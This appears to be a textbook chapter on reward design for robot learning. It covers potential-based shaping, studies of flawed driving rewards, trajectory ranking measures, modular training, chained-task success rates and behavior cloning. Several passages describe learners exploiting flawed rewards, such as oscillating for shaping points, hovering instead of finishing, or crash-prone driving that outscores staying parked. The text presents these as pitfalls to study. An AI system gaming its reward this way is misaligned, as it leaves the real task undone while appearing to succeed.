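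Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) contain a proof for single actions. Adding the shaping reward changes Q*(s, a), the value from the performance difference lemma, to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action remains the best. V*(s) also drops by Φ(s), so the loss from each move, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), does not change.

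The slides include a small example like the bicycle. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the trainer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so stepping back and forth forever earns more than finishing. If the trainer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the same two moves lose 2 points, and the learner does best by going to the goal.

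Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any shaping reward without this form may change which policy is best unless the trainer knows something more about the environment. They used this result to explain several well-known failures of earlier shaping rewards.

### Choosing the potential

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but some make learning much easier than others. The ideal choice is V*. Suppose the robot loses one point for each second before contact. At the start, the best policy needs 10 seconds to reach the circling light, so V* is −10. After one second on the interception route, V* is −9. With V* as the potential, the move scores −1 for the time and +1 for the improvement, for a total of zero. A robot in a settled pursuit is always about 17 seconds from interception, so its potential doesn't change and each move scores −1.

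With this potential, the average reward for a move is minus the loss defined in the performance difference lemma. The rewards for single moves therefore add up to minus the robot's shortfall on the whole task, so doing well on each move guarantees doing well on the task. The trainer can't use this reward directly, though, because nobody knows V* on a real task.

Ng and colleagues used estimates instead. In one grid world they tested, an attempted move succeeded 80 percent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They assumed each attempt made about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half of this value. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential then depended on how many flags the agent had collected, so the state had to record that number.

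Instead of writing a shaping reward, a trainer can use the potential to set the learner's initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner initialized this way makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and practice can correct it.

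### What shaping cannot guarantee

The original theorem is about the best policy, which a robot may never reach. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, because shaping lowers every policy's value in a given state by the same amount. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved that in runs of unlimited length, shaping also preserves the ranking of worse policies, provided they have the same distribution of starting states.

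A trainer still can't predict from these results which policy the robot will have when training stops. Suppose the lamp is behind a wall and the potential is minus the robot's straight-line distance from it. The robot has to move away from the lamp to get around the wall, which loses it shaping points. Early in training, it may learn to press against the wall. Going around would earn the reward for contact, but the robot can't learn that this is better until it has found the route.

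Discounting can make this worse for a learner that looks only a few moves ahead. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still 100 cm from the lamp earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per move. If it stands there forever, its discounted shaping rewards add up to 100, the same total as for driving to the lamp. The theorem still holds, but a half-trained robot may settle for standing still and collecting 1 point per move.

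Shaping also preserves any mistake in the task reward. If the program counts every press of the bumper as contact with the light, driving into the nearest wall is the best policy with or without shaping.

Many common rewards don't follow the potential-based form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid walking, distinguishes potential-based shaping from direct shaping. In direct shaping, the learner receives the current value of Φ on every move instead of the improvement in Φ. A robot can then earn more by hovering near the lamp than by touching it and ending the run.

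Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Control*, tested a direct bonus of this kind, given to simulated walking robots for staying upright. On two of the three tasks, an evolutionary method called OpenAI-ES produced robots that walked without the bonus, but with it they avoided falling by standing still. On the same two tasks, robots trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO fell after a few steps without the bonus and did better with it. On the third task, every algorithm could learn to walk without the bonus, and adding it shortened the distance traveled for all of them. A trainer therefore has to consider the learning algorithm when judging such a bonus.

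### How people design rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied ten of them in detail, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them. In 13 of the 19, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of these 13 were among the ten studied in detail, and none of the eight described separating the hints from the task reward or discussed a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

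The team then compared the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. They had enough information to calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher total. A car that earns points for distance can gain more on half a trip than it loses in a collision.

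For all nine rewards, Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before it scored no better than a parked one. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. The car's average score falls to 0 when one trip in six ends in a crash, so a car that crashes on one trip in ten still scores higher than a parked car. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk US drivers aged 16 to 17 before it scored no better than a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

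Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a car, looked at how it drove, adjusted the reward and trained again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this process with 30 people who had used reinforcement learning in research or taken an in-depth course in it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for a small simulated world.

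In this world, food is in one corner of a grid and water is in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry. Each participant set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward counted as valid if its best policy spent as many steps without hunger as the best policy under a reward only for not being hungry.

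When the food and water were in neighboring corners, 83 percent of the final rewards were valid. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 percent were valid, so the other 53 percent didn't describe the task in every layout. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, but 97 percent of the participants added hints.

The most common cause of invalid rewards was scoring each state by how good it was on its own, as 83 percent of participants did. The algorithm maximizes the total reward, but only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 0.3 for being only hungry. The best policy under this reward is to stand by the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points at almost every step without ever eating.

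Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward was valid in the easier layouts. They ran three standard algorithms on every reward these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the resulting agents performed, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A team that changes its learner therefore can't assume that its old reward will still work.

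### Measuring whether a reward ranks runs correctly

A trainer can examine a reward without training a robot on it. People often find it hard to give a complete run a sensible number of points, but they can usually tell which of two runs is better. Muslimani and colleagues turned this ability into a measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A trajectory is the record of one run. A person compares pairs of runs, the reward orders the same pairs by their total points, and TAC measures the agreement:

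TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only under the person's ranking. The TAC is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, a TAC of 0.9 means that the reward puts 5 percent of the pairs in the wrong order.

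Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with 11 practitioners who chose between rewards for the same food-and-water world. With TAC scores, the practitioners chose a reward that produced a good policy 41 percent more often, and 82 percent of them preferred having the scores.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. All 11 saw the total points for 15 pairs of video clips and knew which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the TAC score after each change to the weights.

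The researchers trained landers on each final reward and tested them in 125 runs. The landers from the group with TAC scores touched down on the pad in 63 percent of runs on average, compared with 20 percent for the group without. The difference is large, but the groups had only five and six people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The participants with TAC scores still adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for the others.

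### Rewards that a model learns or writes

Because tuning by hand took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also had a computer learn the reward from the comparisons. They replaced TAC with a smooth approximation that a learning algorithm can maximize directly. On Lunar Lander and two other simulated tasks, the learned rewards did at least as well as rewards from the usual method of learning from preferences. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they produced more distinct driving styles.

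A language model can also make the comparisons. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) presents EARS, a method in which a person writes a description of the environment and a specification of the task. A language model reads both documents and gives preferences, and the method learns a reward from them. Nobody has to run the robot or label clips for this step.

EARS evaluates its learned reward by comparing how it ranks 500 runs with how the true reward ranks them. The runs come from different stages of training on the true reward, so they show a policy getting better at the actual task. A policy trained on the learned reward may end up in quite different situations. If the learned reward has a mistake that a robot can exploit, the 500 runs may not include any examples of it.

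*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows mathematically that a learned reward can have a low error on its test data and still lead to a policy that falls far short of the best one. This happens mainly because training changes which situations the robot meets. A sufficiently low expected test error guarantees a small shortfall even in the worst case, so more accurate reward models help, but a trainer can't assume that an ordinary low error is low enough.

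The same concern applies to a model that estimates progress from camera images when a robot arm puts a part into a bin. Such a model may give a high score when the part is above the bin or leaning on its edge. The trainer can't tell from a ranking score or an average error how often the model marks these failures as successes, so a person needs to check runs that the model marked as successful. If the part is outside the bin in 8 of 100 such runs, 8 percent of them are false successes. The trainer should repeat the check with runs from the newly trained policy, because the robot may have learned to produce the scenes that the model wrongly marks as successful.

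One safer way to use a progress model is as a potential. The robot then receives the change in estimated progress as an added reward, while its main reward comes from a more reliable source, such as a scale under the bin. Because the theorem allows any potential, a mistake in the progress estimates may slow learning but doesn't change the best policy. This holds only if the estimate depends on the current state alone and the model stays fixed during training.

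### Ordering complete runs before training

Before training begins, the trainer can collect several complete runs, both good and bad, and add up the reward for each. If a bad run scores higher than a good one, the reward needs to be revised. The runs can come from a person with a remote control, a simple script or a calculation. They should all start from the same position and include failures that look good at every step, as well as successes that use a method the trainer didn't have in mind.

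For the circling light, four runs are enough to expose most of the problems. In the table below, the combined reward is 100 points for contact, plus the potential-based reward for distance, minus 1 point per second.

| Run | Result | Points for heading toward the light | Points for reduced distance | Points for heading to the meeting point | Points for contact only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
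| Drives to the meeting point | Contact after 10 s | 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 190 |
| Drives to where the light started and waits | Contact after 42 s | 4 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 158 |
| Pursues the light for 60 s | No contact | 60 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Stays at the center and turns to face the light | No contact | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

There are four ways to pair a successful run with a failed one. The reward for heading toward the light puts all four pairs in the wrong order, so its TAC is −1. The reward for heading to the meeting point orders two pairs correctly, but it gives the waiting robot the same score as both failures, so its TAC is 2/√(4 × 2), or about 0.71. The other three rewards order all four pairs correctly. Only the combined reward also scores the faster success higher than the slower one.

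A reward can pass this test and still fail when the trainer compares averages. Suppose one robot touches the light in half its runs and ends the others 100 cm away, while another is always 10 cm away when time runs out. Under the plain distance reward, the first averages 50 points and the second 90, even though the second never touches the light. The combined reward ranks the first robot higher, because the shaping part adds the same 100 points to every run and only the first robot earns the points for contact. The trainer should also compare mixtures of runs, especially when one kind of failure is much worse than another.

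The test is also useful after training starts. If the robot develops a strange habit, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run that contains the habit, changing it as little as possible to remove the habit, and comparing the total rewards of the two runs. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably encourages the habit, and the trainer should correct it before continuing.

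## Dividing the task into behaviors and training them in order

The robot that follows the circling light has only one behavior to learn, while the noise robot, which chases a light but runs for shelter when it hears a loud noise, has to learn two behaviors and when to switch between them. Dorigo and Colombetti distinguished two ways to train it. In *holistic* shaping, the trainer rewards the whole pattern of behavior from the beginning. In *modular* shaping, the trainer teaches one module to follow the light and another to run for shelter, then trains a *coordinator* to decide which module controls the robot.

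### Why division speeds up learning

Suppose the robot senses the light in one of four directions, the shelter in one of four directions, and the noise as on or off. These readings combine into 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 situations. If the robot has four moves, a learner that treats the task as a whole has 4^32 possible policies, or about 18 billion billion.

The module for following can ignore the noise and the shelter, so it has only four situations and 4^4 = 256 possible policies. The hiding module also has 256. The coordinator chooses between two modules in two situations, which allows four policies, so the three searches cover 516 in total. A real learner doesn't try every policy, but it does need practice in each situation, and dividing the task cuts the number of situations from 32 to 10.

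According to Shalizi, the smaller search saves more time than the trainer spends on the coordinator. The trainer can switch off learning in the two modules once they are good enough, so that the coordinator learns with modules that no longer change. Dividing the task also makes the finished robot easier to understand, but the trainer has to know how the controller splits up the work. Shalizi reports that modular training suits a controller with several specialized parts, while an undivided controller does better with holistic training.

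Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, compared learning a task as two skills with learning it as a whole, on a simulated floor plan with four rooms. One skill moved the agent to a chosen cell within a room, and the other took it through a doorway. After about 100,000 practice steps for both skills combined, the two-skill agent reached its goal in 55.5 percent of runs on floor plans it had never seen. The agent that learned the task as a whole succeeded in 2 percent after 500,000 steps, and only when the goal was in the room where it started. However, the two-skill agent had more help, because a person wrote out its sequence of rooms and doorways for every floor plan, while the other agent received only the positions of the doorways.

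### Rewarding the coordinator

The two basic modules have obvious rewards, such as getting closer to the light or to the shelter. The coordinator is harder to reward because the value of its choice depends on how long the chosen module stays in control.

Suppose a lamp stands 100 cm to one side of the robot and the shelter is 100 cm to the other. The robot drives at 10 cm/s, and six seconds of silence alternate with six seconds of noise. Every second, the trainer rewards the coordinator for choosing the lamp in silence or the shelter in noise. A coordinator with a perfect score drives the robot back and forth over the same 60 cm. The robot never reaches the lamp or the shelter, and it is in the open during every second of noise.

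Another coordinator lets the robot finish each trip before choosing again. The robot reaches the lamp after 10 seconds, during the noise, and sets off for the shelter. It arrives at 30 seconds, just as a new noise begins, waits until the noise stops, and returns to the lamp at 56 seconds. Only 57 percent of this coordinator's choices earn a reward, yet the robot gets to both places. The following and hiding modules are identical in the two robots, so testing those modules would not reveal the difference.

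The trainer could instead reward the coordinator for what the owner wants, such as each arrival at the lamp and each second spent in the shelter during noise. These rewards come late, which normally slows learning. But a coordinator that chooses only at the end of each trip makes only a few choices a minute, so the choice that led to a reward is much easier to identify. If the rewards are still too rare, the trainer can add potential-based shaping.

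### Sequences that need memory

A coordinator that finishes its trips has to remember which trip the robot is on, because it can't determine this from the noise reading alone. Its behavior is therefore a proper sequence in Colombetti and Dorigo's sense. Sometimes the surroundings can replace memory. For example, a robot that fetches objects can tell from the object in its gripper that it should head home.

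In simulated experiments, Colombetti and Dorigo found that robots learned proper sequences better when robot and trainer could communicate. They gave the robot a *reinforcement sensor*, which let it read whether the last signal was a reward or a punishment. This made the signal an input that rules could respond to as well, and rules for recovering from errors emerged during training. For example, a robot just punished for switching trips could learn to switch back.

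Colombetti and Dorigo let the robot signal to the trainer, which helps when the trainer can't tell whether a move is right. For example, if the noise robot drives toward the shelter in silence, it may be finishing a trip, which is correct, or it may have just turned around for no reason, and the two look the same from outside. They also tried having the robot learn to coordinate its behaviors in a simpler setting without ambiguous situations, then transfer what it had learned to the harder one.

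### The Khepera experiment

Urzelai and colleagues divided the controller into modules but trained the modules and their connections together, which they called holistic shaping. Their robot was a Khepera, a round machine 55 mm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and measure ambient light. It drove in a 40 by 60 cm arena with a metal charging bar on one side and a light bulb above the bar. Its task was to keep moving as long as possible, avoid the walls, and recharge when necessary.

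The controller had four modules:

- Wander drove straight ahead.
- Obstacle avoidance was a neural network that chose among four movements.
- Light following drove toward the bulb.
- Recharge kept the robot still until the battery was full.

Only the obstacle-avoidance module learned its movements, and the engineers programmed the other three. Each module calculated an activation level from the sensors and the activity of the other modules, and the module with the highest level controlled the wheels for a short time. The genetic algorithm coordinated the modules by adjusting the connections between them.

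The obstacle avoidance module had a simple local reward of +1 when the activity of the proximity sensors fell and −1 when it rose. Urzelai and colleagues considered a performance of 0.6 good for this module, since only a robot driving forward in a space without obstacles could reach 1.0. The 90 percent threshold they give as an example when describing the method was therefore not achievable for this module in their arena.

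The genetic algorithm judged complete controllers by a different measure. For each action, a controller earned

V × (1 − i) points, where V = |left wheel speed + right wheel speed| / (2 × top speed).

Here i is the activity of the most strongly activated proximity sensor, from 0 to 1. Driving straight at top speed, far from any wall, earns nearly one point. Spinning on the spot earns nothing because the wheel speeds cancel. The formula gives no points for recharging, but each test lasted up to 300 actions and a full battery was enough for only about 200, so a controller had to recharge to keep earning points. To save time, the experiment used a simulated battery that ran down in 50 seconds and recharged in five.

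The algorithm started with 100 random controllers and ran on the real robot for 40 generations, or about two days. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and a controller that never recharged could score at most about 0.5. After only a few generations, some controllers recharged but still scored low because they spent so much time against the walls, so you can't tell from a score below 0.5 whether the robot can recharge. After 25 generations, the best controllers scored above 0.70, and controllers that scored this high coordinated all four modules and did the whole task.

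Urzelai and colleagues estimated that this was almost ten times as fast as earlier experiments that evolved a controller from scratch. They didn't train the same robot one module at a time, so we don't know from this experiment whether modular training would have been even faster.

### Virtual objects and larger objects

The team then added a gripper, and the robot had to pick up small objects and release them outside the arena. Two new modules contained programmed sequences for gripping and releasing but had to learn to distinguish objects from walls. The gripping module lowered the gripper in front of whatever the robot had found. It received +1 if a light barrier between the fingers detected something to grasp and −1 if it didn't. The genetic algorithm kept the settings it had already found for the old modules and adjusted only the new connections.

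The first controllers pushed the objects against the walls, where the gripper couldn't pick them up. Somebody would have had to keep moving the objects back, so Urzelai and colleagues replaced them with *virtual objects*. The computer replayed sensor readings recorded around a real object, as though the robot had just reached one. Each controller got eight virtual objects at random places.

A grip added 0.5 points and a correct release added 1.0. The best robots could deliver at most five real objects in 300 actions, which is worth 7.5 points, or about 8 with the points for driving. Training scores could go higher because virtual objects appeared regardless of the robot's route and the supply didn't run down as real objects would. The difference between a score of 8 and a score of 10 therefore came from deliveries that were impossible in the real arena. When the team tested the best controller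 with eight real objects, it delivered five.

When the researchers replaced the 10 mm-wide training objects with 25 mm ones, the robot sometimes confused objects with walls, and the gripping module's performance dropped. The module's local reward still worked because the light barrier detected large objects too. The module learned the new sensor patterns without further evolution or changes to the other modules. The researchers judged this recovery by the module's own score, which doesn't measure how many large objects the robot could deliver in a run.

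### Success along a chain

A robot can often fail at a long task even when each behavior works well. If a task needs five behaviors in a row, and each independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, the robot finishes 0.95^5, or about 77 percent, of its runs. With ten behaviors, it finishes about 60 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, each behavior would need to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time.

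Studies of robot arms now often report success rates for both subtasks and whole tasks. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model succeeded on 80 percent of single subtasks. When a planning program combined these into household tasks of 2 to 15 subtasks, the robot completed 19 percent of the tasks. If subtasks failed independently, the robot would complete 64 percent of tasks with two subtasks and under 4 percent of those with 15, so compounding failures alone could produce the 19 percent rate.

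*LADDER*, a benchmark for long manipulation tasks, groups its results by task length. The following table compares success rates from one of its simulated suites with the rates expected if failures were independent. The expected rates are calculated from each system's success on tasks with one subgoal.

| Subgoals | Low-level policy alone | Predicted | GPT-Policy | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
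| 1 | 89.6% | | 85.4% | |
| 2 | 28.1% | 80% | 87.0% | 73% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 72% | 75.0% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 58% | 48.8% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 33% | 35.4% | 21% |

In *LADDER* (2026), the low-level policy does far worse from the second subgoal on than predicted from its one-subgoal success rate. It either starts the next subgoal from a bad position or fails to move on at all, and the success rates don't show which. GPT-Policy, another system in the comparison, does better than predicted. This could be because it notices and repeats failed steps, or because the longer tasks are made of easier steps. The predictions are rough because each one-subgoal figure comes from only 48 runs.

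The mix of tasks can distort comparisons between shorter and longer tasks. On the benchmark in *RoboLab* (2026), a model called π0.5 succeeded in about 20 percent of runs with seven subtasks but in none with slightly fewer or more. Most of the seven-subtask runs came from a single task, in which the robot repeatedly put simple cubes and blocks in a bin.

Partial credit can hide how rarely the robot finishes. On *RoboLab*'s complex tasks, π0.5 completed only 13.5 percent of runs but had an average score of 0.44, because its failed runs still averaged 0.35. The same subtask success rate can also produce very different completion rates, depending on how the failures are spread across runs. Suppose a robot attempts ten runs of five subtasks each and fails 10 of the 50 subtasks. It completes eight runs if all the failures fall in the other two, but none if each run has one failure.

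In *HINT* (2026), one model completed 53.1 percent of the subtasks in 20 trials of sorting fruit and vegetables, but no full task. π0.5 completed slightly fewer subtasks, 52.2 percent, but finished two full tasks. With the HINT system added, π0.5 chose targets much better and completed 91.2 percent of the subtasks and 60 percent of the full tasks.

### When one behavior spoils the next

Multiplying success rates assumes that each behavior works as well in the middle of a task as it did when tested alone. In those tests, the robot usually starts from positions like those in its training, but in a chain it starts wherever the previous behavior left it. *LodeStar* (2025) describes the resulting "hand-off" failures, in which one behavior ends in a state that the next can't handle.

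An earlier behavior may count as a success even when it makes a later one fail. In *ManiSkillFormer* (2026), a robot has to grasp a cup, move it over a box and rotate it to pour. If the robot grasps the cup from above by its edge, it holds the cup securely but can't pour by rotating it later. This grasp would still pass a test that only checks whether the cup leaves the table.

*Long-VLA* (2025) measured the effect by running the same subtasks both from a fresh start and in the middle of a continuous sequence. The subtasks succeeded less often in the sequence. *UniCross* (2026) tested a robot hand that grasped an object, moved it and then turned or shifted it between its fingers. The last movement also succeeded less often in the sequence than on its own.

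Wang and colleagues attributed each of their 81 failed runs to the earliest error from which the robot didn't recover within three new planning attempts. Planning errors accounted for 21 percent of the failures, navigation and base positioning for 26 percent, and manipulation for 53 percent. In some of the navigation failures, the robot reached the right counter but stopped where its arm couldn't do the next job properly.

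They left the model unchanged and added several aids around it. Before each manipulation, one aid checked whether the target was within reach and moved the base if it wasn't. Others helped with planning and made small corrections to the gripper's position. Together, the aids raised success from 19 to 47 percent, so better hand-offs explain only part of the improvement.

When one skill ends in a state from which the next cannot start, a trainer can change either skill. *BOSS* (2025) describes methods that widen the range of states from which the next skill can start, and others that train the previous skill to end within the existing range. Widening can become unmanageable in a long chain, because each skill may have to handle an ever larger range of states.

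Nouri and colleagues taught a robot arm to lift a cube by training each later skill to start from the states in which the previous one ended. They first trained the arm to reach the cube until it succeeded in at least 95 percent of runs in three consecutive evaluations. Then they ran this skill 500 times, saved the complete state of the simulator at each success, and started the grasping skill's practice from randomly chosen saved states. They did the same between grasping and lifting. On a real robot, nobody can restore a saved state exactly, so the trainer would have to run the first skill before every practice attempt at the second.

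Each skill also needs a well-designed reward. Nouri and colleagues first based the reward for lifting on the cube's height at each step, and the arm learned to hover partway up, collecting reward without finishing the lift. They then rewarded the arm only for raising the cube above its greatest height so far in the run.

### Which behavior to train first

Nouri and colleagues trained their robot's skills in the order the robot uses them. In *How Robot Morphology and Training Order Affect the Learning of Multiple Behaviors*, Auerbach and Bongard (2009) started training from the end of the task. Their simulated four-legged robots had to walk to an object, grasp it and lift it onto their backs, all with one neural network. Bongard had already found that robots learned more successfully when they practiced grasping before walking rather than after.

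Training therefore began with the object within reach. After each success, the program moved the object one centimeter farther away until the robot failed, and then searched for a better controller. A new controller had to perform at least as well as the old one and still pick up the object at the current or the previous distance. This kept the robot from losing its ability to grasp while it learned to walk.

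Auerbach and Bongard compared four paths for the object. One led straight ahead for 3 meters before going off to the sides, so the robot learned to walk forward before it learned to turn. On the other three paths, the object moved sideways from the start, by different amounts. They tested every path with two robots, one with legs parallel to its body and one with legs splayed to make turning easier, and ran each combination 100 times for 30 hours of computing time.

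They then tested the final controllers with the object at 5,151 positions, most of them new to the robot. The table shows the share of positions where the best controller from each set succeeded.

| Path of the object | Parallel legs | Splayed legs |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, then to the sides | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| Along a curve | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| Diagonally, 22.5 degrees off center | 23.3% | 24.7% |
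| Diagonally, 45 degrees off center | 13.2% | 12.6% |

The ranking was the same for both robots, and results were worse the earlier the path required turning. However, these results are the best of 100 runs, and the average controller succeeded at fewer than 10 percent of positions in every set. The straight path also needed only one test per controller for the first 3 meters, while the others could need two, so some of its advantage may come from fitting more practice into the same 30 hours.

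Training the last behavior first makes it easier to connect one behavior to the next. Once the robot can grasp a nearby object, the trainer knows where a walk has to end. Walking practice can then include the grasp, so a walk that leaves the robot badly placed fails immediately. Training the behaviors in the order the robot uses them is more convenient when only the earlier behavior can produce realistic starting states for the later one.

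### When to divide and what to test at each joint

Dividing a task makes sense when the behaviors use different information and the trainer can define success for each. Each definition should include what the next behavior needs. The robot must grasp the cup in a way that allows pouring, and the mobile robot must stop where its arm can work. If the trainer can't describe a suitable end state, it is safer to train the two behaviors together or to judge the first by whether the second succeeds.

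Before training, the designers should calculate how reliable each part has to be. For a ten-part task to succeed 90 percent of the time, each part must succeed about 99 percent of the time. If that is unrealistic, the robot needs a way to detect a failed part and try it again.

At each transition between behaviors, the trainer should test the next behavior both from its usual starting states and from the states in which the previous behavior actually ends. Suppose a robot places a part successfully in 96 of 100 trials from the usual starting states, but in only 70 of 100 trials after a real grasp. More practice from the usual states can raise the 96 by at most four points and may not raise the 70 at all. The trainer should have the robot practice placing after real grasps, or change what counts as a good grasp.

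Runs of the whole task can also show which stage is weakest. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) counts how many stages a robot completes before its first failure and reports the share of runs that get through each stage. Dividing each stage's share by the previous stage's share gives the success rate among runs that reached that stage. If 18 of 20 runs get through grasping, 12 through carrying and 11 through placing, the rates are 90, 67 and 92 percent, so carrying needs attention first. The placing rate is based on only 12 attempts and could easily change with more runs.

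The coordinator needs its own tests in complete runs that make it switch modules at difficult moments. For the noise robot, the noise should start just before the robot reaches the lamp and stop just before it reaches the shelter. After retraining any module, the trainer should repeat the tests of the handoffs into and out of it, because even an improved module may leave the robot in places where the next module was never trained.

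## Teaching by demonstration

A person who can do a task by remote control can teach it to a robot without writing a reward. The robot records its sensor readings and the person's commands, and a learning algorithm trains a policy to predict each command from the readings. Researchers call this *behavior cloning*. In the circling light example, a person could drive the robot to the meeting point a few dozen times, and the policy could learn that route even though it earns nothing under a reward for heading toward the light.

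Local performance is now how well the policy predicts the person's actions. Trainers usually measure the prediction error on *held-out* demonstrations, which they leave out of the training data so that the policy can't score well by memorizing the answers. Global performance is still success in rollouts.

Wyeth (1998), in *Training a Vision Guided Mobile Robot*, used demonstrations to train CORGI, a small robot with a camera, to find tennis balls while avoiding obstacles. Wyeth pointed out that an operator can demonstrate only a tiny share of the situations a robot will meet, because its position and heading vary continuously, its sensors are noisy and its surroundings change. A cloned policy therefore has to act in many situations that nobody demonstrated, and its own errors lead it into more of them.

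### How a small error grows

Suppose a person repeatedly drives a robot down a corridor two meters wide, at 10 cm/s, never straying more than 5 cm from the middle. A policy trained on these runs steers the robot one degree too far to the left. After 30 seconds, the robot is about 5 cm from the middle, at the edge of what the demonstrations cover.

A little farther on, the camera shows views that match no recording. The robot should steer right, but the person never had to make this correction. The training data therefore contain no example of it, so the policy's error can become much larger. If the robot heads 10 degrees too far left, it hits the wall in less than a minute.

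The held-out demonstrations don't reveal the problem, because the person drove down the middle in those too. The policy's error on them is still one degree.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports this pattern in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple policy learned to predict the steering from the game's images. The kart kept falling off. More demonstration laps didn't help, because they were all very similar and didn't teach the policy to recover from its mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no example to follow when Mario was right against one, and he often got stuck there.

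### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much damage such errors can do. Let each step of the task cost between 0 and 1, where 0 is best. Let ε be the share of moves on which the policy disagrees with the demonstrator, averaged over the states in the demonstrator's own runs. For a run of T steps,

cost of the cloned policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T² × ε.

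T appears twice because the robot has T chances to leave the demonstrated path and can then lose up to one point per step for as many as T steps.

With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, the upper bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This bound is uninformative because a run of 100 steps can't cost more than 100 anyway.

Results this bad are possible. Suppose a policy always gets the first move wrong, predicts the other 99 perfectly on the demonstrator's recordings, and can't recover from its bad start. Its prediction error is 1 percent, but the robot fails at all 100 steps of every run. If the errors are instead spread evenly across the run and the robot still can't recover, it fails at about 37 steps on average.

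The guarantee is much better if the policy has a low error in the states it reaches itself. Let ε now be the error in those states, and let u be the most that one wrong move can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. The extra cost is then at most

u × T × ε,

which follows from the performance difference lemma with the demonstrator as the reference policy. When u is 1, an error of 1 percent over 100 steps adds at most 1 point instead of 100.

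This improvement depends on mistakes being easy to correct. If a wrong move can lose the robot 10 points, the limit rises to 10. If one wrong move can ruin the whole run, u can be as high as 100, and the guarantee is again useless.

CORGI's mistakes were probably easy to correct. Its obstacle detector produced no clear result for 19 percent of new images from the room where Wyeth trained it, yet the robot never collided with anything there. It processed 11 images per second, so it could often detect in the next image what it had missed in the last.

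### Correcting the robot in its own states

To lower the error in the robot's own states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The trainer trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. The policy drives, and the robot records the states it reaches.
3. The demonstrator gives the right action for each of these states.
4. The trainer adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

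In early rounds, the demonstrator can make some of the moves, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in states that a better one would never reach.

The kart drove one lap per round, which produced about 1,000 training examples. After 15 rounds, it no longer fell off the track. With SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among policies from different rounds, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, the policy learned to free Mario from obstacles because the later training data included situations where he was stuck.

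Ross and colleagues proved that one of the policies from these rounds comes close to the better guarantee, with a gap that doesn't grow with the length of the run. This is useful only if a single policy can predict the demonstrator's actions well across all the collected states. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

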